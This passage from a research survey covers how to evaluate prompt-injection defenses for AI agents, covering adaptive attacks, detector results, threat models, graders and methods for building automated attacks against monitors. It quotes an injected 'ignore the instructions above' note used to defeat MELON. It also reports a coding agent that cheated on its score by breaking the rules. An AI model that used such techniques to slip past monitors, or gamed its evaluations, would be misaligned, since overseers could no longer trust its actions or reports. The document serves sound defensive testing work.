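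(The median counts only scenarios in which the attack succeeded. For Protect AI, Nasr and colleagues excluded tasks in which the detector mistook the data to be stolen for an attack and deleted it.)

The injections that got through read like ordinary office notes about a policy or a pending step. A reader can recognize such a note as an attack only by knowing what the user asked for. A detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many real notes, and the first column shows that two of the detectors already prevented the agent from completing almost half of its legitimate tasks.

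With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with or without PromptGuard, so a company relying on PromptGuard there would have had no real protection against this attack. The higher rate with Protect AI, 81%, probably doesn't mean that the detector helped the attacker, since the search varies a good deal from run to run and the excluded tasks change the comparison. PIGuard reduced the attacker's success by roughly a third with both models, but, as Nasr and colleagues note, it is unclear whether it would still do so at a false positive rate that a company could accept. They also tried combinations of detectors and got past those.

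The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini failed in every scenario, with each of the four detectors and with no detector, so that test could not distinguish a good detector from a useless one.

### The gap between fixed and adaptive tests on one model

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defenses against both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same agent, which ran the small open model Qwen3-4B. The defenses were Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Data Sentinel, MELON and MetaSecAlign. The fixed test applied ready-made templates to 420 AgentDojo cases. The adaptive test used six black-box attack programs that revised their injections after observing the agent's behavior. The highest attack success rate against each defense, averaged over the seven, was 21.7% in the fixed test and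 41.8% in the adaptive test. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

The two averages cover different cases, however. Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, all chosen because a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended agent. This selection raises the adaptive average even without any adaptation. The undefended agent's highest ASR also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, which illustrates the problem. The increase was much larger for the defenses that had looked best: from 5.7% to 50.0% for PIGuard, from 6.0% to 30.0% for MELON and from 4.5% to 25.0% for MetaSecAlign.

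A fairer comparison uses the same 40 cases and the same six attacks, with and without each defense. The average ASR was 32.1% with no defense, 33.8% with PIGuard, 27.9% with PromptGuard, 16.3% with Prompt Sandwiching and 12.5% with MetaSecAlign. One case out of 40 changes the ASR for a single attack by 2.5 points, so PIGuard's slightly higher figure means little, but there is no sign that it helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was again higher with PIGuard (18.8%) than with no defense (14.2%).

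PIGuard's results under adaptive attack differ, at 28.0% in *AutoDojo*, 50.0% in this study and 71% in Nasr and colleagues' study, because each group used a different agent and attacker. Attacker strength may also explain why Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign did so much better in this study than in Nasr and colleagues' study. Four of the six attack programs in this study ran on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini-2.5 Pro to write their injections.

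He and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. First, most defenses check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls that text. They don't check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. Second, an automated attacker rewarded for success tends to find one trick and repeat it, so a model trained on its attacks learns to resist only that trick. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from such a program, and most of these were variants of two templates. After training, the success rate of one kind of fixed attack that the training had not covered rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

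### RETA, a defense trained on varied attacks

Their proposed defense, RETA, trains the agent to write down two judgments before each tool call: whether the material it has just read tries to divert it, and whether the call follows from the user's request alone. The training has two stages. First, an attacking model looks for injections that work on the undefended agent. It earns a reward for success and another for novelty. A language model grades, from 1 to 5, how well the strategies already on file explain the new injection, and a grade of s gives a novelty reward of

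r = 1 − (s − 1)/4

A known strategy (s = 5) therefore earns no reward, and an unfamiliar one (s = 1) earns the full reward of 1. In the second stage, the agent trains on the successful injections and earns rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning soundly.

RETA lowered the average adaptive attack success rate from 32.1% to 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B. Against RETA on Qwen3-4B, the most successful single attack worked in three of 40 cases (7.5%). On clean inputs, the agent completed 60.8% of its tasks, nearly as many as without the defense (61.9%). Under adaptive attack, it completed 55.8% of the users' tasks, well below MetaSecAlign's 69.2%.

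These are good results against a moderate attack. The most effective of the six programs had 200 attempts per case, a quarter of what Nasr and colleagues allowed. The description it received of its target covered what an attacker could observe, but not RETA's two judgments. The attack could learn from its failures, but nobody had tailored it to this defense. The developers of ME-Net had similarly tested their image defense with an attack designed for other defenses. An obvious approach for an attacker who knew RETA's design would be to make the injected action appear to follow from the user's request, which is roughly how attackers got past Prompt Sandwiching. He and colleagues themselves found that in some failures the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway.

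### Other defenses that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report a defense with no failures in 15,000 attacks. They put three secrets into a chatbot's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, and tried to extract them by chatting with it. Their attacking program sent ten prompts per round, kept the best five and rewrote them, for up to 500 rounds. Within 25 rounds, five other defenses had begun to leak, though none had failed completely. All five leaked most or all of the secrets within 300 rounds. An input filter lasted 39 rounds, and a version of Prompt Sandwiching lasted 277. The two configurations that never leaked both included an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt.

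The scoring program, like the filter, looked for text from the system prompt, so it could hardly have found a leak that the filter had let through. Rando, Zhang and colleagues had warned in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that defenses resembling their own judge can score almost perfectly without being effective. Here the resemblance also weakened the attack. If a prompt had made the chatbot spell out a secret letter by letter, the response would have passed the filter but scored zero, so the search would have had no basis for keeping that prompt. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, acknowledge that encoded answers can evade both programs.

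They also combined all the defenses except the output filter. Each of these defenses had failed when tested alone, but only 23 of 5,000 attacks on the combination leaked anything. No attack scored above 0.10, and a single secret was worth 0.30, so by this measure no secret got out.

Of the defenses that held up, the most thoroughly attacked was a model rather than a monitor. Kurakin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its external defenses switched off, in 100 scenarios where the attacker wanted an irrelevant but harmless tool call. The model resisted in 87 scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and in 66 at the full budget of 320. Three leading open models resisted in only one. The result depended heavily on which model wrote the injections, and a test using only older Gemini models would have made the defense look nearly perfect. The figure of 87 comes from injections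 that Argon itself wrote. At the same 150 attempts, Argon resisted in about 97% of scenarios when Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, two of the open models, wrote them, and in all or nearly all when an older Gemini model did.

In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service, with the external defenses left on. They used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the same number as Nasr and colleagues. Within 25 attempts, their attacker succeeded in six scenarios and an existing open-source attack succeeded in two. In 2025, the median successful attack on the undefended Gemini-2.5 Pro took 13 attempts, so the newer system is clearly harder to attack. But 25 attempts is still a small budget, and the test doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the monitors and how much from the model.

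A failed attack sometimes provides no evidence that a defense is robust. *RAISED* tested its own defense and several others with PISmith, one of the six programs that He and colleagues used. In most configurations PISmith never received any reward, so it had no signal to distinguish better injections from worse ones. *RAISED* therefore does not report those runs as evidence of robustness.

### How text differs from images

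Defenses for language models have fared much like defenses for image classifiers, but they are harder to test. Image attacks usually have a cap on how much the attacker can change the image, which limits the images the attacker can choose from and makes two defenses tested at the same cap comparable. Rando and colleagues point out that text has no such agreed limit. The attacker can write the whole email, and two emails with hardly a word in common can carry the same instruction. The lack of a limit also makes defenses harder to train. Adversarial training worked on images partly because the developer could search a well-defined set of changes during training. RETA rewards novelty to try to cover a set that nobody has defined, but it can't cover strategies that the attacking model never produces.

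The search is also harder for text than for images. An image can be changed slightly in the direction of the gradient, but no word lies halfway between "invoice" and "receipt", so for text the gradient only helps narrow down which words to try. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 in all, to optimise a 20-token suffix. Kurakin and colleagues report that such methods work less well on larger and more recent models. In 2025, contestants in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues broke every defense they were given, but people's advantage over programs may be disappearing. By autumn 2026, human attackers had nearly stopped succeeding against the newest Gemini models, while the automated attacker of Kurakin and colleagues still succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios.

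Because of these differences, a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. A standard attack measures the robustness of adversarially trained image classifiers fairly well, but an attack on an agent may fail simply because the person or model that wrote it wasn't skilled enough. In both fields, a successful attack proves that the defense can be broken.

An attack's success is usually easier to measure on an agent than on a chatbot. Rando and colleagues argue that nobody can define a harmful answer precisely, and that the language models researchers use as judges make mistakes and are open to attack themselves. Zhan and colleagues observe that a successful prompt injection usually means the agent has called a particular tool, which a program can check. Tests are still difficult to repeat when the target is a commercial service that may change without notice. The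 90% for Model Armor, for example, applies to the version that Google ran in 2025.

### Are beatable filters still useful?

Defenders can reply that few real attackers will make 800 attempts with a leading language model. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, writing that detectors are easy to deploy and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". They recommend detectors as a limited part of a wider defense. Rando and colleagues mention a related view, that complex systems may be secure enough in practice even if they only lower the probability of an attack.

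The fixed tests show how well each defense would stop a casual attacker, and the results vary widely. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut a standard template's success rate from 30% to zero, while Model Armor cut it only to 28%. PromptGuard's protection depended on which template the attacker used. When He et al. tested it on five templates with Qwen3-4B, it stopped three almost completely, including one that had succeeded in 46.2% of cases, but it reduced the success rates of the other two only from 27.4% to 20.0% and from 41.9% to 31.2%.

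A filter can also slow down a determined attacker. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, and if the invoice company's staff read their alerts, dozens of failed emails would give them a good chance of noticing the attack. The delay helps less if the attacker can practise elsewhere first. Anyone can download PIGuard, attach it to a similar agent, test emails against it, and send the company only the one that worked.

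The defenders' argument is strongest for older or cheaper models, because copied attacks still work on them. GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard template in every scenario without a detector, so a filter had no successful attacks to stop. Adding PIGuard reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%.

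## Stating the claim, the attacker and what counts as failure

No test can settle the claim that a monitor "blocks prompt injection". If an attack gets through, the vendor can reply that no real attacker would know so much or try so often, and if every attack fails, a critic can reply that a better attacker would have succeeded. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing image defenses, traces the problem to the lack of a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, according to the guide, claims about a defense are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could defeat the monitor by rewriting its weights.

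Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a language model that rewrites each tool's output to remove suspected injections. They describe its security as perfect across four public benchmarks. Their strongest attack, which ended with an attacker that knew the defense, still succeeded in 30% of cases in one suite of AgentDojo. The two results concern different attackers, which a buyer who reads only the first could easily miss. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo at every query budget tested, under "oracle" policies, meaning policies assumed to be right for each task. Because the result is stated with these conditions, a skeptic can see that the next test is a larger budget or a policy written without an oracle.

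### A testable claim for the invoice assistant

The company with the invoice assistant might hear from its vendor that "the monitor stops fraudulent payments". A version that a test could refute would be longer:

> An outsider can send email to the company's mailbox but controls nothing else that the assistant reads. The outsider knows how the monitor works and which models the company uses, but the only feedback the outsider gets is whether a payment arrives. In each of 100 scenarios the outsider may send 50 emails from up to ten addresses, and the company blocks an address after three flagged emails. The assistant pays money to one of the outsider's accounts in at most 5 scenarios. When nobody is attacking, the monitor blocks at most 2% of legitimate payments.

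A tester who gets paid in six scenarios has refuted the claim. Getting paid by bribing the bookkeeper does not refute it, because bribery is outside the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues insist that such an attack does not break the defense, though it may be useful research. It may also show that the claim covers less than the company needs.

The attacker's goal matters because a monitor can only stop what it inspects. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 66 attacks that had evaded their monitor, which compares tool calls. In 48 of them, the agent's written answer achieved the attacker's goal without needing a tool call, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Those 48 attacks refute the claim that the monitor blocks prompt injection, but not a claim limited to tool calls.

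Narisetty and colleagues propose treating the system prompt and the user's own request as trusted, and everything else as untrusted, including web pages, tool results and saved memory. They add that trusting the user can be a mistake. If the bookkeeper pastes a supplier's email into the request, the attacker's words arrive through the trusted channel. The share of a channel that the attacker controls may matter too. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a fixed attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases in their Slack suite. They suggested that this was because attackers there wrote much of what the tools returned.

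The attacker's knowledge includes facts about the victim as well as the monitor. Debenedetti and colleagues' attack template addressed the model and the user by name. Using the correct names raised its success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, but a wrong user name cut it to 23.2% and a wrong model name to 23.7%. A tester who guesses either name wrong could therefore halve the measured attack success rate.

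In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) separate the attacker's access to the model from its knowledge of the task. Their attacker used a language model to write and revise injections. Against Qwen3-4B, injections tailored to a known task succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and general injections, written without knowing the task, succeeded in 45.2%. Against GPT-5, the overall rates were 4.5% and 4.7%, but the general injections never worked in the travel suite, which the attacker had not practised on. When stating a claim, evaluators should therefore specify whether the attacker knows the exact request, only the kind of work the agent does, or neither.

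An evaluation should specify the attacker's feedback just as carefully. Hofer and colleagues' attacker saw the agent's full response, its tool calls and a numerical score after every attempt. An attacker emailing the invoice company would see only their own bank balance.

If the adversary is the monitored model itself, the claim needs a different threat model, because the model generates every action the monitor inspects and may choose when to misbehave.

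### Kerckhoffs' principle and legitimate secrets

The testable claim assumes the outsider knows how the monitor works. This follows a rule the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule to computer security in 1975. Shostack's *Friday Star Wars* quotes their version: "The mechanisms should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers". The rule suits monitors because a vendor sells the same design to many customers, any of whom may be an attacker or talk to one, and the vendor can't redesign the product every time a customer reveals how it works.

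A defender may still keep a secret if it works like a cryptographic key, which Carlini and colleagues define by two conditions. The secret must be replaceable, so that the defender can easily generate a new one after a leak. It must also be nonextractable, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output is extractable, because an attacker who knows the correct output can subtract it to recover the vector.

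In the invoice company, a secret payment ceiling would be replaceable but easy to extract. An attacker could send invoices for £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000 and see which ones the company pays. An approval code that the bookkeeper types into the bank's own website would be replaceable and also hard to extract, because the assistant never sees it.

### Testing the secret in MELON

Before the agent carries out a tool call, MELON runs the model a second time on the same emails and files, but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarize the content and execute any instructions in it. MELON then compares the tool calls from the two runs. If a call from the real run closely resembles one from the second run, MELON treats the call as coming from the content rather than from the user, and stops the agent.

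Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could plant text but could not see the model's inputs or outputs. They did not say whether this attacker knew about MELON, and they tested MELON with four fixed templates. On Llama-3.3-70B, an average of 1.27% of attacks succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on the same model with their automated search. Without knowledge of the defense, the search reached an ASR of 76%, because it happened to find injections that triggered the harmful call only in the real run. When they gave the attacker MELON's paper and code, the ASR rose to 95%. The attacker now added a note telling any automated system processing the text for a file summarization task to ignore the instructions above and only summarize. In the second run, the model followed the note and made no suspicious call, so MELON had no call to match with the one in the real run.

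The neutral prompt can be replaced. Zhu and colleagues swapped it for a paraphrase and for requests to check grammar, analyse sentiment or translate, and the ASR stayed between 0.95% and 1.43% in a fixed test on GPT-4o. But an attacker can probably extract the prompt. An email with the note about summaries gets through if the hidden prompt asks for a summary and is more likely to fail if the prompt asks for a grammar check, so the attacker learns something about the prompt from each result.

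The attacker may not need to know MELON's neutral prompt. Whatever that prompt says, the second run omits the user's request, so an attacker who knows the task could write an injection that acts only when the request is present. Because this omission is part of MELON's design, the defender cannot fix it by changing the prompt after a leak.

The same weakness affects a proof that Zhu and colleagues offer for a version with n different neutral prompts. They bound the chance of missing an attack by

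exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

where μ is the expected similarity between the real and second runs' tool calls during an attack, and θ is the threshold for an alarm. With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.03%. It holds only if μ is above θ, however, and the attacker's text influences μ. An injection that does nothing without the user's request would push μ toward zero for all hundred prompts at once.

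Secrecy did help a little, since the attacker did worse without knowledge of the design. But most of the damage came from letting the attacker search at all. (The 1.27% comes from AgentDojo's 629 original cases and the other two figures from a selection of 80, so only the 76% and the 95% are directly comparable.)

### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

A vendor may object that nobody will study its source code and rent a cluster of computers to steal £1,240. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break it. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in 24 hours. That standard is right for a research claim about a mechanism, but for a company choosing a monitor, the cost of an attack also matters.

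Still, the objection is stronger against assuming unlimited resources than against assuming full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defense only against attackers unaware of it, and point out that robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but not vice versa. Even the high cost of developing an attack protects less than it seems to if attackers can share that cost. Hofer and colleagues' general injections worked on Qwen3-4B almost as well in the travel suite, which was not used to develop them, as they did elsewhere, so one well-funded attacker could develop such an injection and sell it to many thieves.

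Rate limits and account bans are real obstacles, and a vendor is entitled to count them as part of the defense. The claim must then include them, and the tester must attack with them switched on. Suppose each email has a 2% chance of getting the money and a 10% chance of getting its sender banned, and otherwise nothing happens. An attacker with one address who keeps trying succeeds before the ban with probability

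0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 17%

With ten addresses and a fresh start on each, the probability is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. How well the ban works depends on how well the company can recognise the same attacker under a new name. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker learns nothing from failure, so an adaptive attacker could do better.

An attacker can also avoid the limits by practising on a copy, as with PIGuard, but how much that helps depends on the copy. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimise strings on Qwen3-4B, then tried them on other models. The strings succeeded in roughly 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But anyone can pay for access to the same commercial model that the company uses, and practise on that. If the vendor relies on a monitor that outsiders cannot obtain, the claim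 should include that condition too.

### Choosing an environment

The tester also needs an environment where attacks can run without moving real money, and AgentDojo is the usual choice. Each of its four suites (office work, Slack, travel and banking) simulates applications whose data the agent's tools can read and change. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Placeholders in emails, files and web pages mark where the attacker's text goes.

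The benchmark pairs each user task with every injection task in the same suite, so the 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks in banking make 144 cases. The first release had 97 user tasks and 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 cases for version 1.2.1. All 320 added cases are in the office suite, whose share of the total rose from 38% to 59%. An average over the whole benchmark therefore depends on the version.

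Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that testers can add attacks, defenses and tasks, and a monitor is easy to add. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a guard model before each tool call and measures both the attack success rate (ASR) and the agent's utility.

A company should check how closely the cases resemble its own work. The tools needed for the user's task also suffice for the attack in only 17% of AgentDojo's original cases. In most of the others, a monitor could stop the attack by withholding a tool that the user's task doesn't need. That defense isn't available for the invoice assistant, because it always needs its payment tool. Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results also don't cover payments from a bank account, because they left out the banking suite as less realistic for today's agents.

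The result also depends on how much the user's request leaves the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* sorted user tasks on this basis. In banking, with Gemini-2.5-Flash and no defense, its adaptive attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the request left the most open and 13.9% when it specified everything. With a request like "Pay last week's invoices", the assistant has to take the payee, account and amount from the emails, so a test with fully specified requests would make it look safer than it is.

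Newer environments correct some of these weaknesses. *AgentDyn* (2026) has longer tasks in which some of the instructions the agent finds are helpful, so a monitor cannot succeed by rejecting everything that looks like an instruction. Nearly all the defenses that had been almost perfect on older benchmarks struggled on it. However, Chu surveyed work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to another. The company would have to write its own test for an email that plants a false supplier record in the assistant's memory in March for use in May.

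The best environment for the invoice company is probably a copy of its own mailbox and payment tool, with fictional suppliers and tasks paired as they are in AgentDojo. Results from AgentDojo itself would then mainly be useful for comparing the company's monitor with others.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on a monitored agent should count as successful only if the harmful action took place and the monitor let it through. Text that fools the monitor but not the assistant costs the company nothing, and a payment that the monitor blocks is a success for the monitor. The tester should record the intermediate outcomes as well:

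| Outcome | Did the attack succeed? | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ignored the injected email | No | It had no harmful payment to judge |
| The assistant proposed the payment and the monitor blocked it | No | Caught the attack |
| The monitor allowed the payment, but the account number was wrong and the bank rejected it | No | Missed the attack |
| The monitor allowed the payment and the money arrived | Yes | Missed the attack |
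| The monitor raised an alert, but the money had already gone | Yes | Caught the attack too late |

The rejected payment shows why a single success rate may not be enough. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses two criteria. The strict one requires the attacker's goal to be complete and every required argument to be correct. The relaxed one also counts attempts with wrong or missing arguments. The strict rate measures the harm done, but the relaxed rate is often more informative about a monitor, since a monitor that approves a theft with a misspelled argument would probably approve the correct version. One AgentDojo attack requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the strict success rate was 0%.

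An ASR of zero may also come from an agent that does nothing. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default prompt, but its run records showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. A new system prompt, which told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification, reduced this inaction. Narisetty and colleagues found a 0% ASR in the office suite both with and without a defense, so the result gave no evidence about the defense. They did check that the test was working. In a typical run, the agent read the injection and simply answered the user's question, and when asked directly, it could achieve three of the six attack goals.

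The tester also has to decide before the test what counts as a legitimate action. With no attack present, MELON stopped the agent in nine of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real risks rather than false alarms. The invoice company would probably count such stops as false alarms, because its assistant's job is to act on payment requests in emailed invoices.

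### Executable checks and model-based graders

AgentDojo uses ordinary code to decide whether an attack succeeded. After the run, a function checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes for the attacker's transfer or email. Other benchmarks ask a language model to judge the record of the run. This takes less work to set up and can handle goals that are hard to express in code, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection good enough to hijack the agent may also hijack the model that grades it.

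Graders also make ordinary mistakes. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score attacks during their search, based on the agent's first response, and then compared its scores with the results from AgentDojo's code. GPT-5-mini recognised every attack that succeeded, but only 52.3% of the attacks it called successful on Qwen3-4B had worked, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. Together with its overall accuracy (53.1% on Qwen3-4B and 85.9% on GPT-5), these figures imply that it would have reported an ASR of about 98% on Qwen3-4B, where the true rate was about 51%, and about 20% on GPT-5, where the true rate was about 6%. The comparison is a little harsh, since the grader was guiding the search by scoring the agent's apparent intent, but it shows why a score that is useful for finding attacks should not be used to count them.

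An adaptive attack makes such errors worse because it selects for them. If a grader wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, 100 failed attempts produce at least one false success in 63% of scenarios. The attacker may also learn to exploit the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker chose both the injection and the phrase that the target model was supposed to print, and it earned a high score if the model was likely to print that phrase. It learned to repeat a string of letters and digits 50 times and name that string as its target. Language models tend to continue repetitions, so this earned an excellent score without testing the defense.

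Executable checks can be wrong too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo cases in which the injection overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task. In another case, the agent had to send a colleague a summary, and the check failed the agent if the colleague received more than one new message. Correcting such problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Agent Security Bench had a worse error. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its tools freely, the ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Errors in code are at least repeatable, and anyone who reads the code can find them.

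Whichever method the tester uses, someone should audit the results by hand. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks this way to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. For the invoice assistant, the auditor would confirm in the simulated bank's ledger that the money from every reported success reached the attacker's account, then look up the monitor's decision on that payment.

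The auditor should also check reported failures, and a random sample is usually enough. If 5% of reported failures were really successes, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those successes about 95% of the time. The auditor should read some runs from any group of scenarios with an ASR of exactly 0% or 100%, and give the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request to see whether it can achieve the goal at all.

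The auditor should also test whether instructions embedded in a record can change a model-based grader's verdict. The auditor can give the grader records with known outcomes, including failed attacks that contain instructions to report success and successful attacks that contain instructions to report failure. If the instructions change the verdicts, the tester should replace the grader with an executable check or have people read the records.

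## Building an automated attack for a given monitor

Once testers have a precise claim, an environment and a reliable check for success, they need to write an attack for the particular monitor. Tramèr and colleagues described their whole process for each of the thirteen defenses they attacked, because earlier papers had shown only the final successful attack and not how it was found. Most of that process carries over to agents. The main change is that a language model now usually searches for the attack by writing and revising it, whereas before a program adjusted pixels.

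### From the design to a first attack

Tramèr and colleagues read each paper for reasons why the defense might still fail, and then read its code, which was often more informative. One defense computed log(exp(y)) as its last step. This is mathematically equal to y, but computing it numerically made the gradients unstable, and removing the step broke the defense.

Suppose the invoice company buys a monitor that screens incoming emails. A small classifier gives each email a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Emails that score below 0.3 go straight to the assistant, while a language model reviews the others and decides which to withhold. A tester could list several possible weaknesses from this description alone. The classifier may have learned to detect only the crude wording of old injections, and it may read only the beginning of a long email. An injection that scores below 0.3 skips the language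 model's review. The language model's decisions may also vary, so an email it withholds one day may get through the next.

The tester checks each suspicion with a small experiment. Sending the same email many times is enough to show whether the reviewer's answers vary. Tramèr and colleagues found this weakness in a randomised image defense. It got even unaltered test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the defense made a mistake. If each copy of a malicious email has an independent 5% chance of getting past the reviewing model, the chance that at least one of 50 copies gets through is about 92%.

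The tester then attacks the monitor and the assistant together, starting with the simplest objective that could work, and examines the failed attempts. If the assistant ignored the email, the request needs to be more persuasive. If the monitor withheld the email, the tester should find out whether the classifier or the reviewer was responsible. If the assistant proposed a payment with one digit wrong, the attack has nearly succeeded. The tester uses these findings to update the list of suspected weaknesses and builds the next attack from it.

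### Lessons from the image attacks

Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise keeping the attack simple. Their own attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the papers that proposed the defenses, and they added complexity only after a simpler attack had failed. A tester can usually find out why a simple attack failed, because there are fewer possible reasons than with a complicated one.

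They also advise attacking the whole defense while concentrating on the part that decides the outcome. A tester can do both by separating the search from the final count. In the invoice example, an email that scores below 0.3 never reaches the reviewing model, so the search can ignore the reviewer. The final count should still come from the complete system, with the reviewer switched on.

The objective must also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attack closer to success. A second version of the image defense had a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its developers' attack could improve its objective by raising every detector's score equally, which left the defense's answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues used a consistent objective and cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

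Testers of agents can easily make the same mistake by adding two scores together. Let s(e) be the suspicion score of email e, and let g(e) be the share of trial runs in which the assistant, given that email, proposes the attacker's payment. A natural objective is (1 − s) + g. A harmless newsletter with s = 0.01 and g = 0 gets 0.99, while a promising attack with s = 0.40 and g = 0.35 gets 0.95, so the search keeps the newsletter. A better objective is

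J(e) = min(0.3 − s(e), g(e) − 0.5)

J is positive only if the email avoids review and the assistant proposes the payment more than half the time. The newsletter now gets −0.5 and the promising attack −0.15, so the search keeps the attack.

Changing what the search aims for sometimes makes it easier. Tramèr and colleagues beat one detector by copying the class scores of a natural photograph. For the invoice company, a similar search would start from a genuine change-of-bank notice that the monitor has allowed and look for the smallest changes that turn it into an attack.

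Finally, a tester should try more than one search method. The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so a tiny change to the image makes the output jump, and the gradient at any single point is almost useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step. Accuracy under attack fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training.

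### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and uses these to update how it proposes the next ones. Attacks differ mainly in the propose and update steps, which determine what access they need and where they get stuck.

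**Gradient attacks** need the weights of the target, or of a similar model. They look for a string x that makes the model produce a chosen output t₁, …, t_T, such as a verdict of "safe", by minimising

L(x) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | context, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the output, given everything before it. GCG, which swaps tokens one at a time, is the standard example. It is expensive, and it often reaches a point where no single swap helps although a better string exists. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one of their twelve defenses and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

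Token search can still be a good choice for attacking a monitor with public weights. *Claudini* reports an attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reads a safety policy and labels messages safe or unsafe. The best of 33 existing methods got 47.5% of 40 dangerous requests past it. Coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the search algorithm over two runs of 100 rounds each. Their best version reached 80%, although they had developed it on a single request. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published methods. The agents' few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a stalled search, such as changing some tokens at random. Late in one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to cheat, for example by using a longer string than the rules allowed. Its training score improved dramatically, but its results on new requests did not.

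**Reinforcement learning** needs only the ability to query the target, plus the hardware to train an attacking model. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the method section of the defense's paper and let it make five attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each case. The usual training algorithm compares the attempts in a group with one another. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ (1 for success and 0 for failure), its weight in the next update is

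Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. With one success in a group of eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Against a defense that stops 99% of attempts, this happens in about 92% of groups.

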